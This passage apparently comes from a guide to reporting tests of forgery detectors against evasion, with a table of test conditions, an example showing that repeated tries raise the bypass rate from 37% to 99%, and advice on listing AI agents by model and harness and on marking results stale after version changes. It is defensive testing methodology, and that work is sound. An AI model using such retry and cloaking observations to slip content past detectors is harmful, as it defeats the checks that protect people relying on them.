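| Inputs per cell | 200 forgeries that the detector normally catches and 2,000 genuine documents |
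| Other outcomes | Refusals, errors and unfinished analyses, counted separately from verdicts |
| Versions | Models, thresholds, app release, image library and chip |
| Dates | Tested 1 December 2026; next test by 1 March 2027, or after any change to the versions above |

The number of tries can greatly affect the success rate. In the example with three detectors, random choice let the file through 37% of the time in one try and 99% of the time within ten. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of tries.

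For detectors that check web pages, the columns can be types of visitor, and the testers should save the content each visitor received. For an AI agent, the rows should list combinations of model and harness.

When any listed version changes, the company should mark the affected cells "not tested" until it has new results. If the next release of the phone app shrinks pictures differently, both phone-app results are out of date, including the 5% for Model A.
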